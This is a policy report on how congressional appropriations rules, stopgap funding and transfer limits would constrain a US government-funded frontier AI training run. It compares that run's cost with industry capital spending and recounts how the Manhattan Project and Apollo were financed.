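# Budgetary and political constraints on a US government-funded frontier AI training run

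## How Congress and federal agencies commit money

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model that matches or exceeds the best existing ones. In the United States, private companies pay for these runs and for the clusters they use, whose linked chips, buildings and power supply together cost far more than any single run. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year and could in principle pay for a run. But federal officials can commit money only if a law allows it, and the laws that release money have their own schedules, voting thresholds and detailed conditions. How much the government could put into one AI effort, and how soon, depends largely on those rules.

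In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000, urged lawmakers to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The commission's 12 members unanimously approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which lists this first among 32 recommendations. They asked Congress to give the executive branch funding and "broad multiyear contracting authority" for deals with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill government orders for them first.

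The commissioners named no sum, and Tong noted the lack of a specific investment strategy in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story from the day of the release. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, suggested that a public-private partnership might, for example, speed up permits for data centers, and permits cost the Treasury very little. But any forecast of AI progress that relies on ever larger training runs needs an upper limit on what a funder would pay.

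### From an agency's plan to a payment

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, a law that gives an agency budget authority. Budget authority is the legal power to commit Treasury money for a stated purpose and period. When the agency signs a contract, it incurs an obligation. The payment, which may come years later, is an outlay. News reports often mix these up, so a "$30 billion program" can mean $30 billion in budget authority, obligations or outlays.

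The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. Agencies start drafting their plans about a year and a half ahead. The Department of Defense uses a cycle of planning, programming, budgeting and execution, which its leaders find too slow. In *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform and Other Budget Execution Flexibilities* (2025), the department argued that the rate of technological change requires quicker responses, and it asked for more freedom in how it uses its money.

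The White House Office of Management and Budget reviews the agencies' plans in the autumn. The president must by law then send Congress a combined request by the first Monday in February. The House and Senate are supposed to adopt a budget resolution by mid-April, which limits total new budget authority and divides it among 20 categories such as national defense. The appropriations committees split their share among 12 subcommittees, each of which writes one bill. These shares are binding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that members can block an amendment that would push a bill above its subcommittee's limit. Funding a cluster that needs $10 billion a year would therefore require a larger share for the subcommittee or $10 billion in cuts elsewhere in the same bill. If the Pentagon ran the project, it would compete with ships, aircraft and soldiers'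 pay. If the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency ran it, the money would come from a much smaller bill that also funds the Army Corps of Engineers' dams and harbors.

Congress usually passes authorization laws alongside the bills that provide money. An authorization creates or permits a program but generally doesn't fund it. The best known is the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The fiscal 2026 version covered $882.6 billion of requested spending but provided none of it, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Supporters of a federal AI project could win an authorization for a large sum and still have no money to spend.

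The House Appropriations Committee generally begins sending its bills to the floor in May or June, and the Senate committee in June. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and leaders often merge several bills into one package to achieve this. After the president signs, the Office of Management and Budget must apportion the money, releasing it to the agency in installments by quarter or by project, before a contracting officer can sign a contract.

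| Step | Ordinary timing | Defense bill for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies draft plans | From about 18 months before the fiscal year | |
| President's request | First Monday in February | May 2 to June 26, 2025, in stages |
| House committee reports its bill | May or June | June 16, 2025 |
| House passes its bill | By the end of June | July 18, 2025 |
| Senate committee reports its bill | From June | July 31, 2025 |
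| Bill becomes law | By October 1 | February 3, 2026 |

The dates in the right-hand column come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). The bill took nine months from the first part of the request to the president's signature, and party leaders took most of that time to reach an agreement. After they agreed, the House Appropriations chairman introduced the final package on January 20, the House passed it two days later, and the president signed it on February 3.

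For a new project, the stages before the president's budget request can take longer than Congress does. An AI program that misses the request due in February 2027 would ordinarily wait for the budget for fiscal 2029, which starts in October 2028. Congress sometimes adds money that the president didn't request, but a member of the relevant appropriations subcommittee has to want it.

### Sixty votes, and two ways around the yearly bills

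The House can pass an appropriations bill by a simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can block one by keeping debate open, because ending debate takes three-fifths of the chamber, normally 60 of 100 senators. Neither party has held that many seats for most of this century, so regular appropriations bills need votes from both. Authorization bills face the same threshold. In July 2026, a motion to take up the next defense authorization bill failed even though senators voted 50 to 46 in favor, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, a status report from the Washington research center CSIS. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the size of the defense budget when cuts were proposed elsewhere. A federal AI project in such a bill would have stalled with it, regardless of senators' views on AI.

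Congress can also appropriate money outside the yearly bills. A supplemental appropriation meets a need that the regular cycle did not foresee, usually a war or an emergency. It can pass within weeks when both parties consider the need urgent, as they did during COVID-19, but it still needs 60 votes in the Senate. When the administration was preparing a request for the Iran war in March 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Republicans had found no clear way to get those votes. The White House sent the request in June, for $87.6 billion, and by late August CSIS thought passage unlikely. If a war request cannot pass a divided Senate, urgency alone is a weak basis for predicting a supplemental for AI, since both parties would have to agree that the need is urgent.

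Reconciliation lets certain budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. Both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution that calls for such a bill, and Senate rules limit what the bill may contain. In July 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to provide about $156 billion for defense, available for five years, without any Democratic votes. The simple-majority threshold and multiyear funding would both suit a cluster, but the majority has to hold together and want the cluster more than whatever else it could put in the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, also doubted that military programs can be built on "one-time infusions of cash alone", because they need steady funding afterwards. A cluster would need it too, because it has running costs and its chips age quickly.

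### The rules on a project that lasts several years

The central restriction is the Antideficiency Act, a set of provisions dating back to the nineteenth century. It bars federal officials from spending or committing more than Congress has appropriated, and from signing a contract that obliges the government to pay before an appropriation exists, unless another law permits it. Knowing and willful violations carry up to two years in prison. A cabinet secretary would therefore be committing a crime by signing a contract for three years of chips based on expected appropriations, although a company's chief executive can sign one based on expected revenue.

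Appropriations also limit what the money can be spent on. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon began fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion that Congress had appropriated in earlier years and the department had not yet obligated. Congress had voted this money for specific purposes, such as a class of ship or a particular barracks, so the department could not pool the balances to buy chips, even though the total would cover a dozen very large clusters. In the fiscal 2026 defense act, Congress went further and gave the force of law to its tables of project-by-project adjustments, which had traditionally appeared in an explanatory statement. It also barred the Pentagon from using the act's money to establish any new federally funded research and development center, the kind of contractor-run institution that a government AI laboratory might well resemble.

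Under the same act, money lapses at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress expressly makes it available for longer. Research money usually lasts two years and procurement money three. For five years after that, the agency can use the money to pay bills on contracts it has already signed, but not to sign new ones. The Pentagon may also obligate no more than a fifth of its one-year money in the last two months of the fiscal year.

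Congress can fund an expensive asset that takes years to build by appropriating the entire cost at the start (full funding) or each year's share (incremental funding). Under incremental funding, the contract limits the government's liability to what Congress has appropriated so far, and the contractor can stop work when that money runs out.

The figures below, in billions of dollars, are for a hypothetical cluster that costs $30 billion and takes three years to build, with the last bills arriving in the fourth year. They assume that construction goes at the same speed either way.

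| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Full funding** | | | | | |
| Budget authority | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Obligations | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Outlays | 6 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| **Incremental funding** | | | | | |
| Budget authority | 8 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Obligations | 8 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Outlays | 6 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 30 |

The Treasury pays out the same cash on the same dates under full and incremental funding, but the two methods differ in how much Congress must approve in the first year and how much the government can promise suppliers. With full funding, Congress must fit $30 billion under one year's budget limits, although the Treasury will pay out only $6 billion that year. In return, the agency can immediately place $20 billion of firm orders for the site, the power equipment and the chips that take longest to arrive. With incremental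 funding, the first vote is far easier, but the agency can initially place only $8 billion of firm orders. A chipmaker with other customers has little reason to reserve production for a buyer whose next $22 billion depends on two more acts of Congress.

The assumption of equal speed therefore favors incremental funding. Under incremental funding, a later Congress could also decline to fund the next share, leaving the government with two-thirds of a cluster.

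Budget rules favor full funding up front for capital assets and most weapons, because lawmakers learned to distrust projects that start cheaply and then cannot be stopped. Research programs normally receive their money year by year. A training cluster could plausibly count as a capital asset or a research program, and its classification would determine how much money Congress has to approve at the start. Officials might also divide the cluster into stages that are each useful alone, such as three data halls at $10 billion apiece, and fully fund one at a time. That would satisfy the budget rule, but a training run designed for all three halls would still have to wait for the third.

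Congress can take a middle course with advance appropriations, which it approves now but which become available only in a later year, as it does for veterans' medical care. In the example above, one law could provide $8 billion immediately, $12 billion a year later and $10 billion the year after that. The project would not need a new vote each year, though a later Congress could still cancel the remaining money. The agency could not obligate the later sums until they became available, so advance appropriations do little for a supplier who wants a firm order today.

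The commission specifically asked for multiyear contracts. Ordinarily an agency buys one year's needs at a time. In a multiyear contract it agrees to purchases over several years, gets a better price, and owes the contractor a cancellation charge if Congress stops paying. The fiscal 2026 act forbids any Pentagon multiyear procurement contract worth more than $500 million unless the act itself provides for it, and requires 30 days' notice before the department ends one. The act allows eight exceptions, all for missiles or missile interceptors, some for up to five years and others for up to seven. A $30 billion cluster would be 60 times the $500 million limit. Granting what the commission called "broad" authority would be a considerable departure from how Congress treats even weapons it is anxious to have more of.

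### What the Pentagon can move by itself

The Defense Department can shift some money without a new law. A transfer moves funds from one appropriations account to another, while a reprogramming changes their use within an account. Under the fiscal 2026 act, the secretary of defense may transfer up to $6 billion with the approval of the Office of Management and Budget. The ceiling was the same two years earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Stopgap laws generally carry the previous year's terms forward, so the $6 billion limit presumably still applies in December 2026.

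That is a fifth of the example cluster's cost and less than one percent of the $839.2 billion that Congress appropriated in the fiscal 2026 act. The money must go to a higher priority that arises from "unforeseen military requirements", and it cannot go to an item that Congress has already refused to fund, so an administration could not use a transfer to build a cluster after Congress had rejected it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on transfers and reprogramming explains that any use of this authority is also submitted to the chairs and ranking members of four committees for prior approval. Keeping the project secret would not avoid Congress either, because the Pentagon must give the defense committees 30 days' notice before it starts a special access program, its most restricted kind of classified work.

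A determined president can use transfer authority to move large sums. In fiscal 2020 the Pentagon moved $3.8 billion to barriers on the Mexican border in a single transfer, which took 63 percent of that year's combined transfer limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*. But an AI project would have to compete with routine shortfalls. The department proposed taking money from weapons and technology programs in 2026 to cover rising operations and personnel costs, Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon seeks to shift $4.3B*. Transfers could pay for a site, some power equipment and an early order of chips, but not for the cluster.

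### Stopgaps, shutdowns and the bar on new starts

If Congress has not finished an appropriations bill by October 1, it can pass a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running, generally at the previous year's funding levels. Without one, the Antideficiency Act requires agencies to suspend all work that the law does not exempt, and the government shuts down.

A stopgap funding law inconveniences existing programs but keeps new ones from starting. *119th Congress Public Law 37*, the stopgap of November 2025, barred the Pentagon from producing anything that had no production funding in fiscal 2025 or earlier, and from raising production rates. New research programs also had to wait. In October 2026, under the current stopgap, the trade publication Breaking Defense counted more than 150 new military programs facing delay, according to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026).

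Congress often writes exceptions into stopgap funding bills, which budget officials call anomalies. The White House has asked for several in the next stopgap, including money for Golden Dome, its missile defense project. An AI program with strong political support might get one. If the program began on reconciliation money alone, it would need an exception in every stopgap, because it would not count as one of last year's programs and would otherwise get no stopgap money.

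The damage from a lapse in appropriations depends on how Congress funds the cluster. During the shutdown of late 2025, the Pentagon kept operating partly on unspent balances from earlier years. A fully funded cluster would have had such a balance, so its builders could have kept working. An incrementally funded one could run short of money even without a shutdown. If the example project entered its second year under a four-month stopgap at the first year's rate, it would receive about $2.7 billion for those months instead of the planned $4 billion.

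A four-month wait for full-year funding is realistic. The Pentagon began 21 of the 27 fiscal years from 2000 to 2026 under a stopgap or a shutdown, by CSIS's count, and last started a year with full-year funding in fiscal 2019. Fiscal 2027 brings the count to 22 of 28. In fiscal 2025, the military spent the entire year under a continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Fiscal 2026 opened with the longest shutdown in US history, usually put at 43 days, though the Congressional Research Service counts 42. A stopgap followed on November 12, 2025, and expired on January 30. Funding for much of the government then lapsed again briefly before the full-year defense bill became law on February 3. The Department of Homeland Security went without funding from February 14 to April 30.

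After that, both parties wanted to avoid a funding fight in the autumn before the midterm elections, so they passed the current stopgap a month early. The Senate approved it by 90 votes to 6 on August 8, and the House by 370 to 48 on September 1 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It runs through December 11, 2026. Lawmakers have made little progress on the 12 regular bills. None had cleared Congress on September 1, and the defense bill of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft on November 15. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of that committee, said in November that he heard nobody talking about finishing the bills, only about another stopgap (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

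The obstacle is again the war with Iran. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) describes Democratic senators' offer of billions of dollars to restock Pentagon weapons in exchange for a ban on using the new money for offensive operations. *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* (Henderson, 2026) reports that on December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the talks "a work in progress" and said negotiators had to release a text that weekend. They had not done so by December 4. The White House has suggested that the next stopgap end on March 31. Rosa DeLauro, who expects to lead the House Appropriations Committee in the new Congress, prefers mid-March. With either date, a cluster that needs regular Pentagon money and has no anomaly could not start until fiscal 2027 was nearly half over.

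## What a frontier training run costs and how fast companies pay for one

Any request to Congress would need a dollar figure, and people often confuse three costs of frontier AI. A single training run has so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps a few billion by now. The cluster it runs on costs tens of billions. Four large technology companies each spend more than $100 billion a year on capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, and only part of that goes to training.

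### One run and the cluster under it

The best documented recent estimate is for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks what goes into AI development, put the cost of training it at $490 million. Its researchers estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, a common unit of AI computing equal to one hour on an Nvidia H100 chip, and priced those hours in two ways. Renting them at $1.90 to $2.20 each comes to about $490 million. Adding the electricity bill to the share of the chips' value that the run used up gives the same total. Both methods rely on the same estimate of hours, which the researchers had to infer from xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement doesn't confirm that estimate.

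Newer flagship models probably cost more. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database as of July 2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, but the database covers only some models. Epoch's *Trends in AI* dashboard from November 2026 shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. If costs have risen at that rate since Grok 4, a top run at the end of 2026 would cost nearly $3 billion.

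Forecasts have tended to be higher. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected training runs to cost close to a billion dollars in 2024 and up to ten billion within two years. But Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025).

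The final run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only a tenth went to the final runs for released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. At two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 23 and 12 percent of research computing spending. Salaries add to these costs. Epoch AI earlier estimated that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of a model's development cost. A government laboratory that started from nothing would need both the experiments and the staff, so a budget that covered only the final run could be too small by a factor of ten. Hiring an existing company would avoid some of this spending, because it has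 already done many of the experiments.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A gigawatt is roughly the electricity use of a million American homes. The estimate prices a hypothetical site part by part, from Nvidia servers and network equipment to buildings, substations and fiber, and assumes that all its power comes from the grid. The annual cost is about $8.5 billion when the price of each part is spread over its life and the cost of capital is included. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the chips go out of date in three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

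At this price, the $30 billion cluster in the earlier budget example would have a capacity of about 800 megawatts. Companies already run bigger ones. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes an Indiana site with 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Its estimated cost is $39.3 billion, which should rise to $72.9 billion in 2028. These site estimates also come to about $38 million per megawatt, so they are probably based on the same cost model and don't test it independently.

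### Owning the machines or renting them

A government that owned its machines would have to fund the whole cluster. A one-gigawatt cluster costs $38 billion, and the government would need nearly all of that before training began. Under the full-funding rule, Congress might have to provide the entire amount in one year. The agency would also need money for replacement chips within several years.

A renter pays only for the time used. A one-gigawatt cluster costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, so renting one for 100 days would cost about $2.3 billion plus the owner's profit. The Pentagon's $6 billion transfer authority could in principle cover that, if the run met the authority's conditions, but it could not cover buying the cluster.

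AI companies themselves rent computing capacity on a large scale. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026), which relies on CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus. Either party can end the deal on 90 days' notice. This would suit a federal agency, which is not allowed to promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated. But if the owner gave notice early in a 100-day run, the agency could lose the capacity before the run finished.

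Staying at the frontier costs far more than renting a cluster once. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Part of this computing serves paying customers, so the companies recover some of the cost. A government laboratory that worked only for federal agencies would have to get its whole budget from Congress.

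### What the largest companies spend in a year

The four biggest spenders, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. The plans below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). All sums below are in billions of dollars.

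| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent in the third quarter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | 210.2 |

The quarterly total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet says its spending will "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. The asset manager Vanguard gives a consensus forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027, up from $777 billion in 2026, for what seems to be a somewhat wider group of companies. In the same forecast, spending stays roughly level from then until 2030.

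These sums pay for more than training. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter total went to its cloud division, which runs ordinary business software as well as AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that some of the industry's spending goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Most AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and those developers use much of their share to answer customers' requests. No company publishes the portion of its spending that goes to frontier training.

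The companies can't keep increasing their spending at this rate out of income. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, totaled $62 billion in the year to September, down 70 percent from the year before. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter.

The companies have nevertheless signed purchase commitments that reach years ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of them, more than the $839.2 billion that Congress appropriated in the fiscal 2026 defense act.

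### Epoch AI's "Manhattan Project" calculation

Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates what the United States could train if it devoted the same share of its economy to AI computing as it once did to the atomic bomb or the moon landings. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of gross domestic product, which Berg and Ho convert to about $122 billion a year. NASA's budget during Apollo peaked at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. They assume the project spends the larger sum every year for three years, $732 billion in all.

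The next step turns dollars into arithmetic operations. An H100 performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price. Berg and Ho expect that ratio to improve by 30 percent a year, so a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing in the second year and 1.69 times as much in the third. They set aside a fifth of the money for things other than hardware. All the chips then work on a single run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the rate. Multiplied together:

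0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

They made a second estimate from Nvidia's sales. If those kept growing on trend, American buyers would acquire about $230 billion of AI hardware a year. A project that took control of most of it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027 lies between the two estimates. A run of that size would use about 500 times the compute of the largest run known at the time and 10,000 times that of GPT-4, and it would come roughly two years ahead of the trend in training compute.

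Berg and Ho assume ample investment and political support because they wanted to find the physical limits. Their answer is therefore an upper bound on what suppliers could deliver to a buyer with no spending limit, and it doesn't estimate what Congress would approve. The second route also requires private companies to hand over chips they would otherwise use. Berg and Ho list other reasons for doubt: a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, a buyer this large would push up prices, and developers need time for intermediate experiments before they can trust a run so much bigger than the last.

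Data from 2026 support the cost side of the calculation better than the power side. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. Using that rate instead of 30 percent raises the first result slightly, to 1.4 × 10²⁹. But Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, which they thought new gas plants could supply. In *Colossus 2*, a profile of xAI's second Memphis site, Epoch AI estimates that the site had 1.1 million H100 equivalents and 946 megawatts to run them in June 2026. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 23 gigawatts, more than the combined 15.7 gigawatts of all 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks worldwide.

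Much of the gap seems to arise because Berg and Ho appear to have reduced the power in line with the chips' 40 percent utilization. Chips at 40 percent utilization still draw much more than 40 percent of their peak power, and Epoch AI assumed about three-quarters for Grok 4. A single run of this size in one place by the end of 2027 therefore looks infeasible, regardless of how Congress votes.

The comparison with private spending has also changed since July 2025. Amazon's planned $220 billion for 2026 is close to the Apollo figure, and Meta, the smallest spender of the four companies, will exceed the Manhattan Project figure. Together the four will spend in one year about what Berg and Ho's project would spend in three. Berg and Ho's figures imply a GDP of about $30.5 trillion. Amazon's planned spending is 0.7 percent of that, Meta's is just under 0.5 percent, and the four companies' total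 is 2.4 percent, which is three times the Apollo peak and six times the Manhattan Project's. The true shares for 2026 are slightly lower because the economy has grown, and some of the spending takes place abroad.

So a federal project on the scale of these precedents would no longer outspend the industry, although $244 billion a year would still equal 29 percent of the fiscal 2026 defense act. Its advantage would be that the government could put all of its money into one cluster, while companies spread theirs over many sites and millions of customers. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the Manhattan Project's share would buy about three gigawatts a year, compared with 1.2 gigawatts at Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in late November 2026. Delivery might be the harder problem, because companies have already booked the suppliers of chips and power equipment years ahead.

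The date has also slipped, because nobody has started buying for such a project and three years of purchases starting in 2027 would end in late 2029.

### From decision to running cluster

xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*. Berg and Ho note that 16 months would normally count as very impressive for a similar project. By September 2024 the site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and by February 2025 it had twice that, as Epoch AI records. It was small by current standards, at around 300 megawatts, so two newer sites offer a better guide to what a government would have to match.

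| | Colossus 2, Memphis | New Carlisle, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | February 2025 | February 2024 |
| First large section running | October 2025 (239 megawatts, $9.1 billion) | June 2025 (398 megawatts, $15.1 billion) |
| More than 900 megawatts running | June 2026 ($35.8 billion) | March 2026 ($34.5 billion) |
| Time from clearing to that point | Under 16 months | Just over 25 months |

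Epoch AI estimated the dates and costs, mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gives a build time of 2.1 years for gigawatt sites, and that large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

The measured build time depends a good deal on where the count starts. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024 and has seven buildings running within seven months, whereas Epoch's dates give 16 months. Neither count includes the time the company spent choosing a site and negotiating for power before work on the land began, and companies seldom disclose when they decided to build. For Colossus 2 that earlier period was evidently short, since xAI bought a warehouse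 in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running six months later, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*.

A federal AI program that missed the next budget request would ordinarily wait 22 months, from December 2026 to October 2028, for its first funding. xAI took about 16 months to go from bare land to 946 megawatts at its Colossus 2 data center.

Companies need few approvals to spend money on these sites. In a listed American company, executives draw up the capital plan and answer to the board for it, and shareholders don't vote on it. Plans can therefore change within the year. Between January and July 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their capital plans by at least $50 billion in total. By contrast, the White House's June request for Iran war money was still stalled in Congress in late August.

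AI developers without a large established business must also persuade investors, lenders and cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the leading ones among them plan projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their profits, but that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Your AI Reference reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, the same amount as Berg and Ho's figure for a year of the Manhattan Project at its peak.

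Investors can punish a company for a spending plan after the fact. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day in October, after it reported $51.4 billion of quarterly capital expenditure, disappointing earnings and slower growth in its search business. Chittum puts the loss at $500 billion of market value. A board that expects more drops like that may cut the next year's spending plan, and can do so as quickly as it raised the last one.

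Public authorities regulate data centers' land use, power and pollution. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI placed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Its power strategy has drawn legal challenges. OpenAI's Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centers across the United States, had 0.3 gigawatts operating in April 2026, with more than nine projected by 2029. By then OpenAI had pulled out of an expansion at its main site in Abilene, Texas, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Residents were opposing a Michigan site, and Lordstown, Ohio, where another Stargate site was under way, had banned further data centers.

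## The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The US-China commission named its proposed AI program after the Manhattan Project, and Berg and Ho took their spending levels from that project and the moon landings. The government funded both projects. The Army paid for the atomic bomb from large wartime accounts, and almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. NASA had to win an open vote in Congress every year, and its appropriations peaked four years before Apollo 11 landed.

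### How the Army paid for the bomb

Federal support for atomic research began in early 1940 with $6,000 for experiments at Columbia University. On October 9, 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's wartime research, to find out whether the country could build a bomb and what it would cost. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush needed further approval before starting production. That December, officials were still awarding sums like the $400,000 that the physicist Ernest Lawrence received to continue his work on separating uranium. Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942, gave the job to the Army Corps of Engineers, and approved full construction in December 1942.

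Spending then rose almost fiftyfold in two years. The figures below are approximate, in millions of dollars of the time.

| Year | Spent | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1942 | 20 | 20 |
| 1943 | 340 | 360 |
| 1944 | 940 | 1,300 |
| 1945 | 610 | 1,910 |
| 1946 | 280 | 2,190 |

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 1 percent of federal outlays and 0.4 percent of GDP, but dates the peak to 1946. That date must be a mistake, because Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944 as the year of highest spending and counts $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, which leaves only about $0.3 billion for 1946.

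Robert Patterson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the Manhattan Project drew on appropriations to the Corps of Engineers and on a fund called "Expediting Production", which he controlled as under secretary of war. When the War Department needed more money, he and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, met House appropriators in closed, off-the-record sessions. They told the members that the requests for these two accounts were so large because of a secret project, but the members did not know what it was for.

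A few congressional leaders knew more. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went with Marshall and Bush to see the speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the majority and minority leaders. They said the US was racing Germany to build an atomic weapon and asked for the money to finish it. In June they told four senators. The Congressional Research Service, citing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and others, calls the result essentially a "blank check" from leaders who were "completely in the dark". That description is wrong about the leaders who were briefed but fits nearly everyone else in Congress. Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the sum at $800 million and the number of lawmakers who knew at seven or eight. The secret still nearly got out. Rayburn once saw one of these lawmakers talking to a reporter with a guilty look, and took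 the reporter aside to appeal to his patriotism.

By February 1945, "Expediting Production" had run short, and Patterson asked a House subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into it. He told the members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several other questions. They raised no objection. But Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, and letting four discreet members of Congress tour the main sites.

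About 120,000 people worked at those sites, and members of Congress were hearing rumors of waste from constituents. The War Department had already turned away Harry Truman's Senate committee on war spending. The project had to stay secret for only another five months, until the bombing of Hiroshima, and it might not have stayed secret through another year of budget requests.

### Contracts without competition

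The First War Powers Act, which Congress passed within two weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, let the president exempt war contracts from the usual contracting laws. Groves could therefore choose companies and negotiate with them directly. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A company on such terms can start building before the design is settled, because the government pays for the changes. The project's speed also depended on priority ratings for scarce materials, according to the Manhattan District's own history (1947).

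An early estimate put the Manhattan Project's cost at $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was about 15 times as much. Part of the increase came from pursuing several ways of making bomb fuel at once, because nobody knew which would yield enough. Groves built plants for three methods of enriching uranium, as well as Hanford's reactors for plutonium. The two largest enrichment plants cost about half a billion dollars each. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent of the money went to plants for bomb fuel and only 4 percent to the laboratory at Los Alamos.

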